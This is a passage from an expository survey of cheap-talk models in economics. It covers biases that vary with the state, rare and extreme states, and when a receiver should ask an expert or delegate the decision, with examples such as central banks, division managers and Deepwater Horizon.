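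This affects who should advise whom. In one of Dilmé's examples, a firm assigns two workers to a joint project. One learns how much effort the project needs and advises the other, who decides how much effort they both make. One worker finds effort more burdensome than the other, so their ideal effort levels diverge as the required effort rises. If the adviser is the worker who finds effort less burdensome, the bias is upward and grows with the state, from small at the bottom, where the running total starts, to largest at the top, where there are few higher states left to affect.

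If the workers swap roles, the bias becomes downward and the disagreement adds up from the highest states, where it is greatest. In any given state, the workers disagree by the same amount whichever of them advises. But when the bias is kθ and k is small, the residual variance (the average squared error) is about k/9 with the low-cost worker as adviser and about 2k/9 with the roles reversed. Dilmé proves that reversing the roles never improves communication when states are equally likely and the bias increases with the state.

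### Rare states

If some states are more likely than others, the receiver's best response to a message is no longer the middle of the cell. Let f(θ) be the probability density of the state. Where f falls as the state rises, the lower part of each cell is more likely than the upper part, so the receiver chooses an action below the middle. In a cell of length ℓ, the action is below the middle by about ℓ²/12 times the proportional rate at which f falls. Dilmé interprets this shift as a bias of the receiver's own.

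At a boundary, a receiver who leans low has the same effect as an adviser who leans high. Both of the available actions are lower than the midpoints, so the upper cell must be longer to keep the adviser indifferent. The growth rate of ℓ² becomes

8 · [b − (f′/f) · ℓ²/12],

where f′ is the slope of the density. Multiplying ℓ² by f^(2/3) absorbs the second term, which leaves a rule of the same form as before:

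f^(2/3) · ℓ² rises with the state at the rate 8b · f^(2/3).

This is Dilmé's general formula, which reduces to the earlier one if the density is constant. If the density rises in proportion to the state and the bias is constant and upward, the receiver leans in the adviser's direction, and ℓ² is 4.8bθ instead of 8bθ.

A bias creates less vagueness when it occurs in rare states, but rare states themselves receive vaguer advice. Suppose one group of states is a thousand times less likely than another. A thousand to the power of two thirds is a hundred, so a bias in the rare states adds only about one hundredth as much to ℓ² in the ordinary states as the same bias over an equally wide range of ordinary states would. If the lowest fifth, with its upward bias of 0.005, consists of such rare states, the formula gives cells of about 0.009 in the ordinary states above, compared with 0.09 when all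 states were equally likely.

An upward bias in ordinary states can make advice about rarer, higher states much vaguer, even if nobody disagrees there. If there is no further bias, f^(2/3) · ℓ² stays constant as the density f falls, so where states are a thousand times rarer, ℓ² is a hundred times larger and the cells are ten times longer. For example, suppose the adviser has an upward bias of only 0.00001 in the ordinary states, which occupy the lower half of the range, and none above. The cells are about 0.006 long by the middle of the range and about 0.06 long in high states a thousand times rarer. With a bias of 0.0001 in the ordinary states, the formula gives cells of 0.2 in the rare states, so a single message might cover a large part of them. A downward bias in the ordinary states would not have this effect, because the vagueness would spread downward, away from the rare high states.

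Rarity alone does not make advice vague. If the bias is zero in every state, the adviser can report every state exactly, however unlikely some are. But a limited vocabulary can produce the same tenfold lengthening as a conflict of interest. Dilmé also considers equilibria with far fewer messages than the bias would allow. As the bias becomes negligible, these approach the best use of a limited vocabulary by two parties with identical interests. The quantity f^(2/3) · ℓ² is again the same everywhere, so cells are ten times longer for states a thousand times rarer.

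Higher stakes in rare states can offset their rarity. In an appendix, Dilmé allows the receiver's loss from a given error to vary with the state, and finds that this affects communication in much the same way as the likelihood of the state does. For squared losses with a weight on each state, the formula holds with f replaced by the density times the receiver's weight. A receiver who loses a great deal from errors in high states chooses a higher action within each cell, which counteracts the pull of the likelier low states. If the receiver's loss from an error of a given size is a thousand times larger in states that are a thousand times rarer, the two effects cancel, and cells are the same length in the rare states as in the ordinary ones. If the loss is only ten times larger, the cells in the rare states are still about 4.6 times as long. The weights in the adviser's own losses do not affect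 the cells.

All of this assumes that the density changes little within a single cell. If it drops abruptly, a small shift in a boundary can have a large effect. Suppose that there is no bias in this part of the range, that the cells below the drop are 0.05 long, and that states above it are a thousand times less likely. If a boundary falls exactly at the drop, the next cell is also 0.05 long, because the states within it are equally likely. If the drop instead comes 0.049 above the last boundary, the next cell includes some rare states. The receiver's action must still be 0.025 above that boundary, and rare states have so little effect on the action that the cell has to extend about 0.2 into the rare range. The tenfold rule is therefore reliable when the density declines gradually over many cells, but at best a rough guide when ordinary and rare cases are sharply separated.

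### When closer interests make advice worse

When an adviser's bias is constant, bringing the adviser's interests closer to the receiver's improves the advice. This may not hold if the bias varies, because disagreement in one range of cases can offset vagueness caused by disagreement in another.

With the inward bias 0.04(0.5 − θ), the equilibrium with the most cells has eight, and the residual variance is 0.0022. Suppose the adviser's disagreement with the receiver halves in every state above 0.5 and stays the same below. The equilibrium with the most cells now has seven, of lengths 0.011, 0.090, 0.153, 0.193, 0.201, 0.189 and 0.162, and the residual variance rises to 0.0026. The top cell grows from 0.032 to 0.162, so the adviser gives much vaguer advice about high states despite agreeing more closely with the receiver about them.

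Above 0.5, the cells shrink again because of the downward bias. Halving that bias makes the adviser more willing to send the higher message at each boundary, so the cells shrink more slowly.

Dilmé applies this to central banks. A central bank with a long-term goal may want investors to respond to current conditions less strongly than they would like, which gives it an inward bias. If a new governor is as concerned as the old one about low states but more relaxed about high ones, communication about high states gets worse. When Dilmé places the agreement point at 0.6, making the governor more relaxed about low states at first improves communication everywhere, because less vagueness builds up on the way to the middle. If the bias in the low states keeps shrinking, the lowest point of the running total eventually jumps from the bottom of the range to the top. Vagueness then builds downward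 from the top, and relaxing the governor further about low states makes communication about those states worse.

Chen and Gordon (2015), in *Information transmission in nested sender–receiver games*, study when closer interests guarantee better advice. Roughly, they call one game nested in another if the two parties' ideal actions are closer together in it. They show that, under some conditions, the receiver's expected payoff is higher in the nested game, which generalises comparisons that Crawford and Sobel made in the original model. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the shadow of catastrophe*, summarise the requirement as closer ideal choices plus a regularity condition. They say their own model differs partly in allowing for an agreement point.

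The inward example depends on having an agreement point. If the bias is upward in every state, the running total starts at the bottom and only rises, so disagreement in one range never cancels vagueness from another. Reducing the bias in any range then shortens the cells in that range and above it, and leaves those below unchanged. Dilmé proves this for small biases of either sign and notes that it agrees with Chen and Gordon's result. He finds the same for a bias that points outward from a single agreement point.

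With an inward bias, the improvement is certain only if the disagreement shrinks by the same proportion in every state. Halving it everywhere halves ℓ² everywhere, so the cells become about 30 per cent shorter.

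## Where a bias that varies with the state comes from

Often an adviser and a decision-maker would take the same action in the normal case, but one of them wants to react more strongly to anything unusual. The adviser's bias, which is the gap between their ideal actions, then grows with the distance from the normal case. An adviser who wants the stronger reaction has an outward bias, and one who wants the weaker reaction has an inward bias.

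The effect on advice depends on the ratio between the two reactions. Suppose the state θ is measured from its expected value, the adviser's ideal action is Aθ, and the receiver's is Bθ. The receiver would take action Aθ only if they believed the state was (A/B)θ, so the adviser wants to overstate the state by kθ, where k = A/B − 1. This kθ replaces the bias in the rule for cell lengths. A positive k gives the outward pattern, with its constant ratio r between neighbouring boundaries, and a negative k gives the inward one. Several different relationships lead to a conflict of this form.

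### One signal, two weights

*Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015) studies two parties who both want the action to match the state and disagree only about how reliable the adviser's signal is. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees a signal σ that either equals the state or is a random number unrelated to it. Neither party can tell which, and each knows how reliable the other thinks the signal is.

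Suppose the adviser thinks the signal is right with probability 0.9 and the receiver thinks 0.6. If the signal is noise, the best guess is 0.5, so each party's ideal action is a weighted average of the signal and 0.5. For the adviser this is 0.9σ + 0.05, and for the receiver it is 0.6σ + 0.2. After a signal of 0.8, the adviser wants the action 0.77 and the receiver, if they knew the signal, would choose 0.68. The bias function is the difference between the two:

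b(σ) = 0.3(σ − 0.5).

The signal takes the place of the state here, because only the adviser knows it. In general the bias is (c − p)(σ − 0.5), where c is the adviser's confidence in the signal and p is the receiver's. The bias is outward if the adviser is overconfident (c > p) and inward if the adviser is underconfident (c < p).

In the example, k is 0.9/0.6 − 1, or 0.5, so an adviser who sees 0.8 would like the receiver to believe that the signal was 0.95. With this k, r is about 3.73, and in the equilibrium with infinitely many cells the outermost boundaries are at 0.366 and 0.634. All signals above 0.634 share one message, which leads the receiver to choose 0.69. A receiver who knew the signal would choose 0.58 at the bottom of that cell and 0.8 at the top. About 73 per cent of signals fall into the two outermost cells, but by the receiver's own estimate, the receiver still gets nine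 tenths of the benefit of an exact report of the signal.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the adviser or the receiver is right about the signal's accuracy. Kawamura calls the adviser overconfident only by comparison with the receiver. If the signal really is right nine times in ten, the adviser has judged it correctly and the receiver trusts it too little, but the cells are the same. An accurate adviser whom the receiver distrusts therefore has as strong a motive to exaggerate as an overconfident one whose receiver judges the signal correctly.

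An underconfident adviser may send the same moderate message for a wide range of signals. Suppose the adviser trusts the signal with probability 0.5 and the receiver with probability 0.8, so that k is −0.375. The equilibrium with the most cells has three, of lengths 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the adviser says something like "I'm not sure" two thirds of the time. The receiver's average squared error about the signal is 0.025 in this equilibrium, but 0.021 if the adviser can only say whether the signal is high or low. Kawamura suggests that it may be better not to let an underconfident person send a moderate message. Gordon's stability test also selects the two-message equilibrium here.

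Two messages remain possible however much the adviser's confidence differs from the receiver's, so severe overconfidence and severe underconfidence can both lead to yes-or-no advice. An adviser less than half as confident as the receiver would rather not speak at all, as would an adviser with a steep inward bias. Kawamura offers this as a strategic reason why people with low self-esteem avoid giving their views.

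Kawamura cites studies that found overconfidence among lawyers, policy experts and security analysts, but also one by Friedman and colleagues (2004) that found physicians more often underconfident than overconfident about their diagnoses. He also points out that advisers who want to look competent to a receiver who does not know how good they are have a similar incentive to report close to what everyone already expected.

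Slight overconfidence can improve the advice if the adviser also has an ordinary upward bias. Suppose the receiver trusts the signal with probability 0.8 and the adviser wants an action 0.032 higher than the evidence supports. If the adviser's confidence is also 0.8, k is zero, and dividing 0.032 by the receiver's weight gives a constant bias of 0.04. The equilibrium has four cells and a residual variance of 0.0132, as in the fixed-bias model. If the adviser's confidence is 0.84, the bias becomes 0.04 + 0.05(σ − 0.5). The equilibrium then has five cells, of lengths 0.020, 0.085, 0.166, 0.280 and 0.450, and the residual variance about the signal falls by about a quarter, to 0.0098. Overconfidence reduces the disagreement about low signals and increases it about high ones. The reduction matters more because an upward bias at one signal makes advice less precise about every higher signal.

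### Managers who speak for their own division

In a company with several divisions, each manager knows their own division's conditions best, but headquarters has to coordinate the divisions. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a company with two divisions. Each division loses profit when its decision differs from what its local conditions call for, and loses δ times as much when its decision differs by the same amount from the other division's decision. A multinational, for example, saves money by selling similar products everywhere but loses sales where the product does not suit local tastes. Local conditions in each division are uniformly distributed around zero. Headquarters maximises total profit, while each manager puts a weight λ, between ½ and 1, on their own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's.

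Take δ = 1 and a manager who cares only about their own division, so that λ = 1. Suppose the local conditions call for a decision of 1, and the other division's conditions are expected to be 0. If headquarters knew this, it would set the manager's decision at 0.6 and the other division's at 0.4, as a compromise. The manager would prefer 0.9 and 0.6, which is what headquarters would choose if it believed that the local conditions called for 1.5. The manager therefore wants to overstate every departure from normal by half, in either direction. This is the k of 0.5 from the overconfidence example, and it produces the same pattern of cells. In general, for a manager reporting to headquarters,

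k = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ).

The bias is outward and disappears only if the manager weighs both divisions equally or the divisions have no need to coordinate. Alonso and colleagues attribute managers' partiality to pay schemes and career concerns, since a manager's skill and effort show up mainly in their own division's results. A company could instead pay managers for the whole firm's performance, but this would weaken their motive to work hard on their own division.

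If the managers make their own decisions and talk to each other, each still wants to exaggerate, so that the other will accommodate them more. The overstatement is then

k = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ).

In the most informative equilibrium, a fraction k/(3 + 4k) of the listener's uncertainty remains after the advice. The table shows this fraction when managers care only about their own divisions.

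| Need for coordination (δ) | Manager reports to headquarters | Managers talk to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 13% | 16% |
| Very large | 14% | 14% |

As coordination becomes more important, headquarters responds less to what any one manager tells it, so the managers exaggerate more. Talk between managers improves, because each pays more attention to the other to avoid mismatched decisions. Alonso and colleagues find that when λ is at most 17/28, or about 0.61, a company does better to leave decisions with the divisions, however important coordination is. This runs against the usual case for centralising. Headquarters does better only if the managers are more partial than this and the need for coordination is large enough.

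*Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari, 2008) allows the divisions to differ. Each manager in the basic model cares only about their own division, and each division has a dependency between 0 and 1 that measures how much of its loss comes from poor coordination. When the managers decide for themselves, manager i would like manager j to match division i's local conditions completely. Manager j moves only a fraction of the way, so manager i's bias is again outward, and it shrinks as manager j accommodates more.

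Suppose the dependencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The manager of the dependent division moves about 76 per cent of the way towards what the other manager reports, while the manager of the independent division moves about 5 per cent of the way. The independent manager's reports can therefore be fairly useful, and their outermost message covers two thirds of the states on each side of normal. The dependent manager's outermost message covers about 99 per cent of each side, so the listener learns little beyond whether conditions are above or below normal. Since the two managers care equally little about each other's profits, the difference in the quality of their reports comes entirely from how much each listener needs to coordinate with the other division.

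Rantakari finds that firms like this often do best by treating their divisions unequally. If adapting to local conditions is equally valuable in both divisions, headquarters should take control of the less dependent one and leave the other to its manager. This keeps the less dependent division's manager from exploiting their stronger position.

### A central bank that wants to move expectations

Stein's *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989) explains why the Federal Reserve might announce ranges for its goals when it cannot credibly announce exact ones. In the model, as Conlon describes it in *Can the government talk cheap?*, the Fed has a target exchange rate T, which the public does not know, and a publicly known target interest rate of zero. A larger money supply next period would raise the exchange rate but lower the interest rate, so the Fed will compromise and set the money supply at T/2.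 But today's exchange rate depends on the money supply the public expects, and the Fed would hit today's target if the public expected T.

The adviser here is the Fed, the receiver is the public, and the action is the public's forecast of the money supply. An accurate forecast is T/2 and the Fed wants a forecast of T, so the bias is T/2. Because the public expects the Fed to compromise, it will forecast T only if it believes the target is 2T, so k is 1. T is spread evenly around zero, so the bias is outward, away from zero on both sides. Each boundary between messages is about 5.8 times as far from zero as the one before it, so the outermost message covers about 83 per cent of the targets on each side. The Fed doesn't intend any harm, but it wants the public to act today on a policy that it will only half carry out tomorrow.

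Conlon objects that the equilibrium requires the public to react very abruptly to small changes in wording. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which the conflict is constant, rather than varying as in Stein's model. A regulator tells a bank how much risk it wants the bank to take, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank always prefers 1/24 more. In equilibrium the regulator announces "low" (0 to 1/2), "medium" (1/2 to 5/6) or "high" (5/6 to 1). After "medium", the bank expects a target of 2/3 and takes a risk of 17/24. A regulator whose target is exactly 2/3 could instead announce "between 5/12 and 5/6". If the bank took this literally, it would choose exactly 2/3. But other regulators would shade their ranges too, the bank would learn to discount them, and the equilibrium would collapse.

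It survives if the bank reacts to an unfamiliar announcement in a way that the regulator dislikes, for example by becoming far too cautious. Conlon considers such abrupt reactions implausible. His objection applies to fixed biases as well as varying ones. It is strongest where the adviser can name any range and expect to be taken literally, and weaker where the parties have settled on a short scale, such as an analyst's buy, hold and sell. An investor who hears "somewhere between hold and buy" will probably treat it as one of the usual ratings, in which case the analyst gains nothing by inventing a new one.

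### Conflicts that arise before anyone speaks

An adviser can also create or avoid a conflict through what they do before giving advice. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), an expert chooses what to learn about the action that would be best for the expert and the action that would be best for the decision maker. The two actions are only partly aligned.

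The bias depends on what the expert learns. Suppose the two ideal actions have an average of zero, the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. If the expert learns their own ideal action x, the best estimate of the decision maker's ideal is x/2. The bias is therefore x/2, which is outward, and k is 1, as in Stein's model. If the expert instead learns only the sum of the two ideals, each party expects their own ideal to be half the sum. They then want the same action whatever the sum is, so the expert can report the sum exactly.

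Self-serving research can therefore leave the expert worse off. If every value of x in its range is equally likely, an expert who learns x has an expected loss of 36 per cent of the variance of x, because the decision maker discounts the advice and the messages are vague. The loss is 25 per cent for an expert who learns the sum. When the correlation between the interests is above 0.8, learning x is better for the expert in this example, and the conflict does arise. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations*, note that the expert loses more from selfish research when extreme values are relatively common, which gives the expert a reason to gather balanced information.

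Deimen and Szalay find that asking for advice is better than handing over the decision when the expert chooses information equally useful to both. An expert who has the final say learns x and acts on it. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, that would leave the decision maker no better off than choosing without advice, while the balanced report removes three quarters of their expected loss.

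Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, considers an adviser who has to pay for information. In every equilibrium of his model, the adviser passes on everything they have learned. Their report may still be vague, because they have no reason to pay for detail that they could not credibly report. In the uniform case with squared losses, an adviser with an upward bias can also be more precise when recommending a larger action, contrary to the usual pattern.

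Financial stakes work in a similar way. In *Cheap Talk With Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, Antić and Persico (2020) study two parties whose conflict of interest depends on a parameter that each chooses before they talk. In the main application, investors obtain shares in an enterprise by trading on an equity market. Antić and Persico work out when a party would pay for a larger stake and when it would have to be paid to take one, allowing for the stake's effect on the advice that follows. They do not need to assume that the most informative equilibrium will result.

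Whether the resulting bias varies with the state depends on how the stakes enter the payoffs. In one example from Antić and Persico's (2020) *Supplement to "Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest"*, each party's ideal action is the state minus their own parameter, so the bias is the difference between the two parameters. It can be upward or downward, but it is the same in every state and changes only when someone trades.

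The bias can vary with the state when the adviser and receiver own unequal shares of a profit. Suppose an action a yields a profit of θa, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and each party receives a share of the profit and bears a personal cost of a²/2. Each party's ideal action is their share multiplied by θ. If the adviser owns 60 per cent and the receiver 40 per cent, the bias is 0.2θ. The bias is outward, because the parties agree when θ is 0 and the adviser wants a higher action than the receiver when θ is 1. Since k is again 0.5, the adviser can describe poor prospects precisely but gives the same message for every θ above 0.27. If the adviser sold the receiver a tenth of the company before learning θ, they would hold equal shares and the bias would disappear.

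### Reading a bias function off an adviser's position

The shape of an adviser's bias depends on the reaction it wants from its audience, which can seldom be inferred from its job or financial interest alone. Stein's central bank has an outward bias because it wants the public to react more than an accurate forecast would justify. Dilmé's central bank has an inward bias because it wants investors to react less than they would like to.

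A bias that varies with the state can come from the receiver's circumstances as well as the adviser's. A division manager whose preferences never change will exaggerate more when headquarters has more reason to coordinate, with k rising from 0.2 to 0.8 as δ goes from 0.25 to 4. In Deimen and Szalay's model of catastrophes, the conflict exists only because the receiver alone bears the cost of changing course. In such cases, an adviser's bias could vary steeply with the state even if the adviser had disclosed all their own interests.

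The slope is also hard to judge from ordinary cases. In the overconfidence example, the two parties' ideal actions differ by at most 0.015 when the signal is within 0.05 of its expected value, but by 0.15 at either end of the range. Someone who saw only ordinary signals could easily mistake this adviser for one with a small, constant bias or none, although the advice about extreme signals is much coarser.

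Different causes can produce the same function but need different remedies. The overconfident expert, the division manager and the larger shareholder all have a k of 0.5, so a receiver could not tell them apart by the pattern of their messages. Paying managers partly for the whole firm's results would reduce their bias, and selling shares would remove the shareholder's. Neither would help with the expert, who already wants what the receiver wants. The expert and the receiver need to agree on how reliable the signal is, and a record comparing past forecasts with outcomes could help them do so.

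## Extreme cases: asking the expert or handing over the decision

A receiver who cannot change an adviser's interests can still hand the decision over to the adviser, which economists call delegation. The adviser then uses everything they know, but to pursue their own goal. When the bias is outward, whether to ask for advice or delegate depends partly on how often extreme cases occur, because the two parties disagree most about those.

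Deimen and Szalay work this out in a model of catastrophes. An expert learns the state θ, which measures how far conditions are from what everyone expected and can be any number, positive or negative. The action 0 is the status quo. If the action is y, both parties lose (y − θ)², and the receiver loses a further γy² for departing from the status quo. The expert therefore wants the action θ and the receiver wants aθ, where a = 1/(1 + γ). Apart from a term that the action doesn't affect, the receiver's loss is proportional to (y − aθ)², which the figures below use as the measure of that loss.

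The two agree at the status quo, and the gap between their ideal actions, (1 − a)θ, grows without limit as the state moves away from it in either direction. The expert's wish to overstate, called k in the previous section, equals the cost parameter γ. When γ = 1/3, a is 0.75, as in the earlier outward example.

### One message for everything beyond a point

Even when states can be arbitrarily extreme, there is always an outermost boundary, and the expert sends the same message for every state beyond it.

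Let m(t) be the mean excess at t, the average amount by which states above t exceed it. A receiver who hears only that the state is above t takes the action a(t + m(t)). For t to be a boundary, the expert's ideal action there, which is t itself, must lie halfway between this action and the one that the next message down leads to. The lower action is less than at, because all the states in that cell are below t. So t is less than the average of at and a(t + m(t)), which rearranges to

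t < a · m(t) / (2(1 − a)).

Deimen and Szalay assume that the density of the state is log-concave, meaning roughly that its tails fall at least as fast as an exponential curve. Then m(t) never rises with t, so the right-hand side stays bounded as t grows, and no boundary can lie very far out. At a sufficiently extreme state, the receiver's response to "at least this bad" falls short of what the expert wants, so the expert strictly prefers that message to any milder one and cannot be indifferent, as a boundary would require.

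The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves back to back, is a convenient example because its mean excess is the same everywhere, about 0.71 standard deviations. With a = 0.75, no boundary can lie more than 1.06 standard deviations from normal. In the equilibrium with infinitely many cells, which again crowd together around the agreement point, the outermost boundary on each side is at about 0.67. About 39 per cent of the states on each side lie beyond it, and the receiver responds to all of them with an action of about 1.03 in that direction. A receiver who knew that conditions were five standard deviations from normal would choose 3.75, but the expert cannot get the receiver past 1.03, because experts with milder news would also use any message that did.

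### Comparing the two for a uniform state

If the expert decides, the receiver's error is (1 − a)θ, and the expected loss is (1 − a)² times the variance of the state. If the receiver asks and then decides, the expected loss is a² times the residual variance. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the variance remains after the advice.

Suppose that every state between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As in the outward example, each boundary is a fixed fraction ρ of the next one out, and the condition that the expert be indifferent at each boundary gives ρ + 1/ρ = 4/a − 2. On the positive side, the cells have lengths 1 − ρ, ρ(1 − ρ), ρ²(1 − ρ) and so on. Weighting the average squared error within each cell by the cell's length gives the residual variance as the sum of a geometric series:

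(1 − ρ)³/12 · (1 + ρ³ + ρ⁶ + …) = (1 − ρ)² / (12(1 + ρ + ρ²)).

The variance of the state is 1/3. Dividing by it, and then dividing top and bottom by ρ, gives the share of the variance that remains, which is the previous section's k/(3 + 4k) in terms of a:

(ρ + 1/ρ − 2) / (4(ρ + 1/ρ + 1)) = (1 − a)/(4 − a).

At a = 0.75 the share is 1/13. Asking gives the receiver an expected loss of 0.043 times the variance, and handing over the decision gives 0.0625 times the variance, so asking is better. As multiples of the variance, the two losses are a²(1 − a)/(4 − a) and (1 − a)². They are equal at a = 0.8, and handing over is better above that. At a = 0.9, the loss is 0.026 times the variance from asking and 0.010 times the variance from handing over.

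For the fixed-bias model, Deimen and Szalay credit Dessein (2002) with the result that the receiver prefers to delegate whenever interests are close enough for advice to have any influence. In the uniform case, for example, delegation gives the receiver an expected loss of b², while an equilibrium with N cells leaves a residual variance of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which exceeds b² for any N of two or more. The result does not hold for every distribution, since Chen and Gordon give conditions on a Beta distribution under which informative advice beats delegation. A bias that grows with distance from an agreement point makes asking more attractive, because the receiver gets nearly exact advice about ordinary cases and avoids the expert's largest overreactions.

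### More variance and heavier tails

Deimen and Szalay separate two ways in which the world can become riskier. In one, every departure from normal grows by the same factor. If all states double, so do the boundaries, the actions and the errors, and the expected loss quadruples whether the receiver asks the expert or hands over the decision. This kind of increase in variance hurts the receiver but never changes which arrangement is better.

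This neutrality depends on the disagreement growing in proportion to the state. Suppose instead that the expert has a constant bias of 0.3. If states run from 0 to 1, the receiver's expected loss is 0.09 from handing over the decision and 0.083 from acting on the prior, so acting on the prior is slightly better. If states run from 0 to 2, the expected loss from handing over is still 0.09, while the expected loss from asking is 0.17.

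The other kind of risk makes extreme cases more likely relative to moderate ones. Deimen and Szalay stretch large departures from normal by a greater proportion than small ones, then rescale to keep the variance the same. This makes states very close to normal and very far from it more likely, and those in between less likely. They prove that advice then conveys less information, provided that the ratio of the old density to the new one rises and then falls moving outward, and that the parties' interests differ enough. For a family of distributions that runs from the uniform through the triangular to the Laplace, the result holds however small the disagreement. The share of the variance left after the best advice is (1 − a)/(4 − a) for the uniform, (1 − a)/(3 − a) for the triangular and (1 − a)/(2 − a) for the Laplace. The loss from handing over the decision is the same in all three cases,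 because it depends only on the variance.

| With a = 0.75, as multiples of the variance | Uniform | Triangular | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual variance after the best advice | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| Receiver's loss from asking | 0.043 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| Receiver's loss from handing over | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Value of a above which handing over is better | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

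With the triangular distribution, the break-even point is a = 0.75. There, handing over the decision does as well as asking the expert in the equilibrium with infinitely many cells, and better than asking in any equilibrium with finitely many. The normal distribution has no closed formula, but Deimen and Szalay calculate an upper bound on the loss from asking. At a = 0.68, that bound is 0.087, while the loss from handing over is 0.102. If the state instead has a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the loss from asking is 0.112, so the receiver should hand over the decision.

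Much of the difference already appears with the crudest advice. Learning only whether the state is above or below normal removes three quarters of the variance if the state's distribution is uniform, two thirds if it is triangular and half if it is Laplace. Finer messages add detail mostly near the status quo and cannot close this gap. In the Laplace example, about 97 per cent of the remaining variance comes from the two outermost cells.

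Asking the expert works worse in extreme states than the receiver's average loss suggests. In the Laplace example with a = 0.75, asking gives a smaller error than handing over for many moderate states, but a larger one for every state more than about 2.1 standard deviations from normal. Beyond that point, the error from asking grows three times as fast as the error from handing over. In the 2021 version of their paper, Deimen and Szalay report that heavier tails also raise the worst-case loss from asking relative to the worst-case loss from handing over. In their equilibria with four messages and a = 0.75, the largest error from asking is about 1.05 times the largest error from handing over if the state is uniform, and 1.56 times if it is triangular.

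Within this family, the shape of the tails affects which arrangement is better only if a is between 2/3 and 4/5, that is, if the receiver's cost of adapting, γ, is between 1/4 and 1/2. If a is below 1/2, the receiver would rather ignore the expert than hand over the decision, whatever the distribution. Heavy tails can even favour asking if the expert chooses what to learn, as in Deimen and Szalay's 2019 model, because they discourage the expert from doing selfish research.

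### Deepwater Horizon

Deimen and Szalay illustrate the model with the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out in 2010. BP, which owned the drilling rights, is the receiver, and the subcontractors who did the drilling are the expert. The state is the drilling conditions, such as the pressure below the seabed, which could be unexpectedly high or low. BP had budgeted time and money for a plan that suited the expected conditions, and changing it meant costly delay. Experts suggested significant changes, but BP mostly kept to its procedures. It used 6 centralizers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the well, instead of 16.

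Between 1990 and 2009, the share of the Gulf's oil that came from deepwater wells rose from 4 to 80 per cent. In the model, adding another onshore well resembles an increase in variance and calls for no change in who decides. Moving into deep water makes extreme conditions disproportionately likely, which favours letting the experts decide. Deimen and Szalay claim only that their model illustrates some of the forces at work, not that it describes the case adequately. They mention the Challenger shuttle in 1986 and the delayed evacuation of Germany's Ahr valley in 2021 as similar cases of inadequate response to experts' warnings.

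The caution matters because the receiver's response in the model is too weak for two reasons. The receiver learns only that conditions are extreme, not how extreme, and would respond too weakly even if it knew the exact state, because it alone bears the cost of changing course. In the Laplace example with a = 0.75, the loss that both parties share, (y − θ)², averages a quarter of the variance when the receiver asks the expert. It would still average a sixteenth if the receiver knew the state exactly, so vague advice accounts for three quarters of the shortfall and the receiver's reluctance for the rest. The proportions in the real case could be very different. A recommendation of 16 centralizers is precise, and a company that understood it and used 6 may have found it too expensive. Letting the experts decide would address both causes, while better communication would address only the vagueness.

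### Extreme states with a constant bias

Advice about extreme states can fail even when disagreement does not grow with the state. Ambrus and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with extreme states*, keep Crawford and Sobel's constant bias but let the state be unbounded. When the tails are thin, the number of cells has no upper limit and can be infinite. The quality of the advice still depends on the size of the bias, which determines how coarse the messages are in the central part of the distribution. When the tails are fat, the number of cells always has an upper limit. However small the bias, the receiver's expected payoff then falls without limit as the tail gets heavier.

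The mean excess, which is the average distance of states beyond a boundary, helps to explain the difference. Suppose the bias b is upward. The lowest cell has no lower end, and at its upper boundary the adviser must be indifferent between that cell's message and the next one up. The average state in the next cell must therefore be 2b further from the boundary than the average state in the lowest cell. If the lower tail is thin, as in a normal distribution, states below a very low boundary are on average only just below it. The next cell can then be short, which leaves room for another message further down the tail. If the tail is fat, the average distance below the boundary grows as the boundary moves down. A lowest cell whose boundary is far down the tail then needs a very long cell above it, and only a few cells fit.

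With a normal distribution, then, the extra messages all describe states in the direction opposite to the adviser's bias. An adviser who always wants a higher action can describe very low states in detail but has only one message for all sufficiently high states.

In this setting, the loss from handing over the decision is b², whatever the shape of the distribution's tails. With a bias of 0.01 that loss is 0.0001, while the loss from asking the expert has no upper limit. Ambrus and Zhao point out that researchers in finance, macroeconomics and climate economics commonly use fat-tailed distributions, and conclude that an expert in these fields may struggle to inform a policymaker credibly even when the two want nearly the same thing. Zhao's *Publications & Working Papers* still lists the study as a working paper, so its result has had less scrutiny than the others in this section.

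### Letting the adviser choose within limits

The receiver can also let the adviser choose from a restricted set of actions, which falls between asking for advice and handing over the whole decision. The receiver must commit to this in advance. Otherwise they could infer the state from the adviser's choice and would be tempted to take their own ideal action instead. An adviser who foresaw this would exaggerate again, and the arrangement would turn back into cheap talk.

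Take the uniform case with a = 0.75 and states from −1 to 1, and suppose that the receiver allows any action between −c and c. The expert takes the action θ when it lies within the limits and goes to the nearest limit otherwise. The best limit satisfies

c = a · E[θ | θ ≥ c].

The right-hand side is the action the receiver would choose on learning only that the state is at or beyond c. A lower limit would restrain the expert more than the receiver wants, and a higher one would restrain the expert too little. In this example, c is 0.6 and the receiver's expected loss falls to 0.0225 times the variance, about half the loss from asking and about a third of the loss from unlimited delegation.

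The best limit gives the expert more room when the distribution has heavier tails. It is 1.04 standard deviations for the uniform distribution, 1.22 for the triangular and 2.12 for the Laplace, with losses of 0.023, 0.031 and 0.050 times the variance. In all three cases, delegating with the best limit does better than either asking the expert or delegating without limits. Deimen and Szalay note that the best possible delegation rule always does better than communication, but they compare communication only with unlimited delegation. They know of no restrictions that bind experts trying to prevent a catastrophe. They leave open the question of interval delegation, in which the expert may choose anything within a range.

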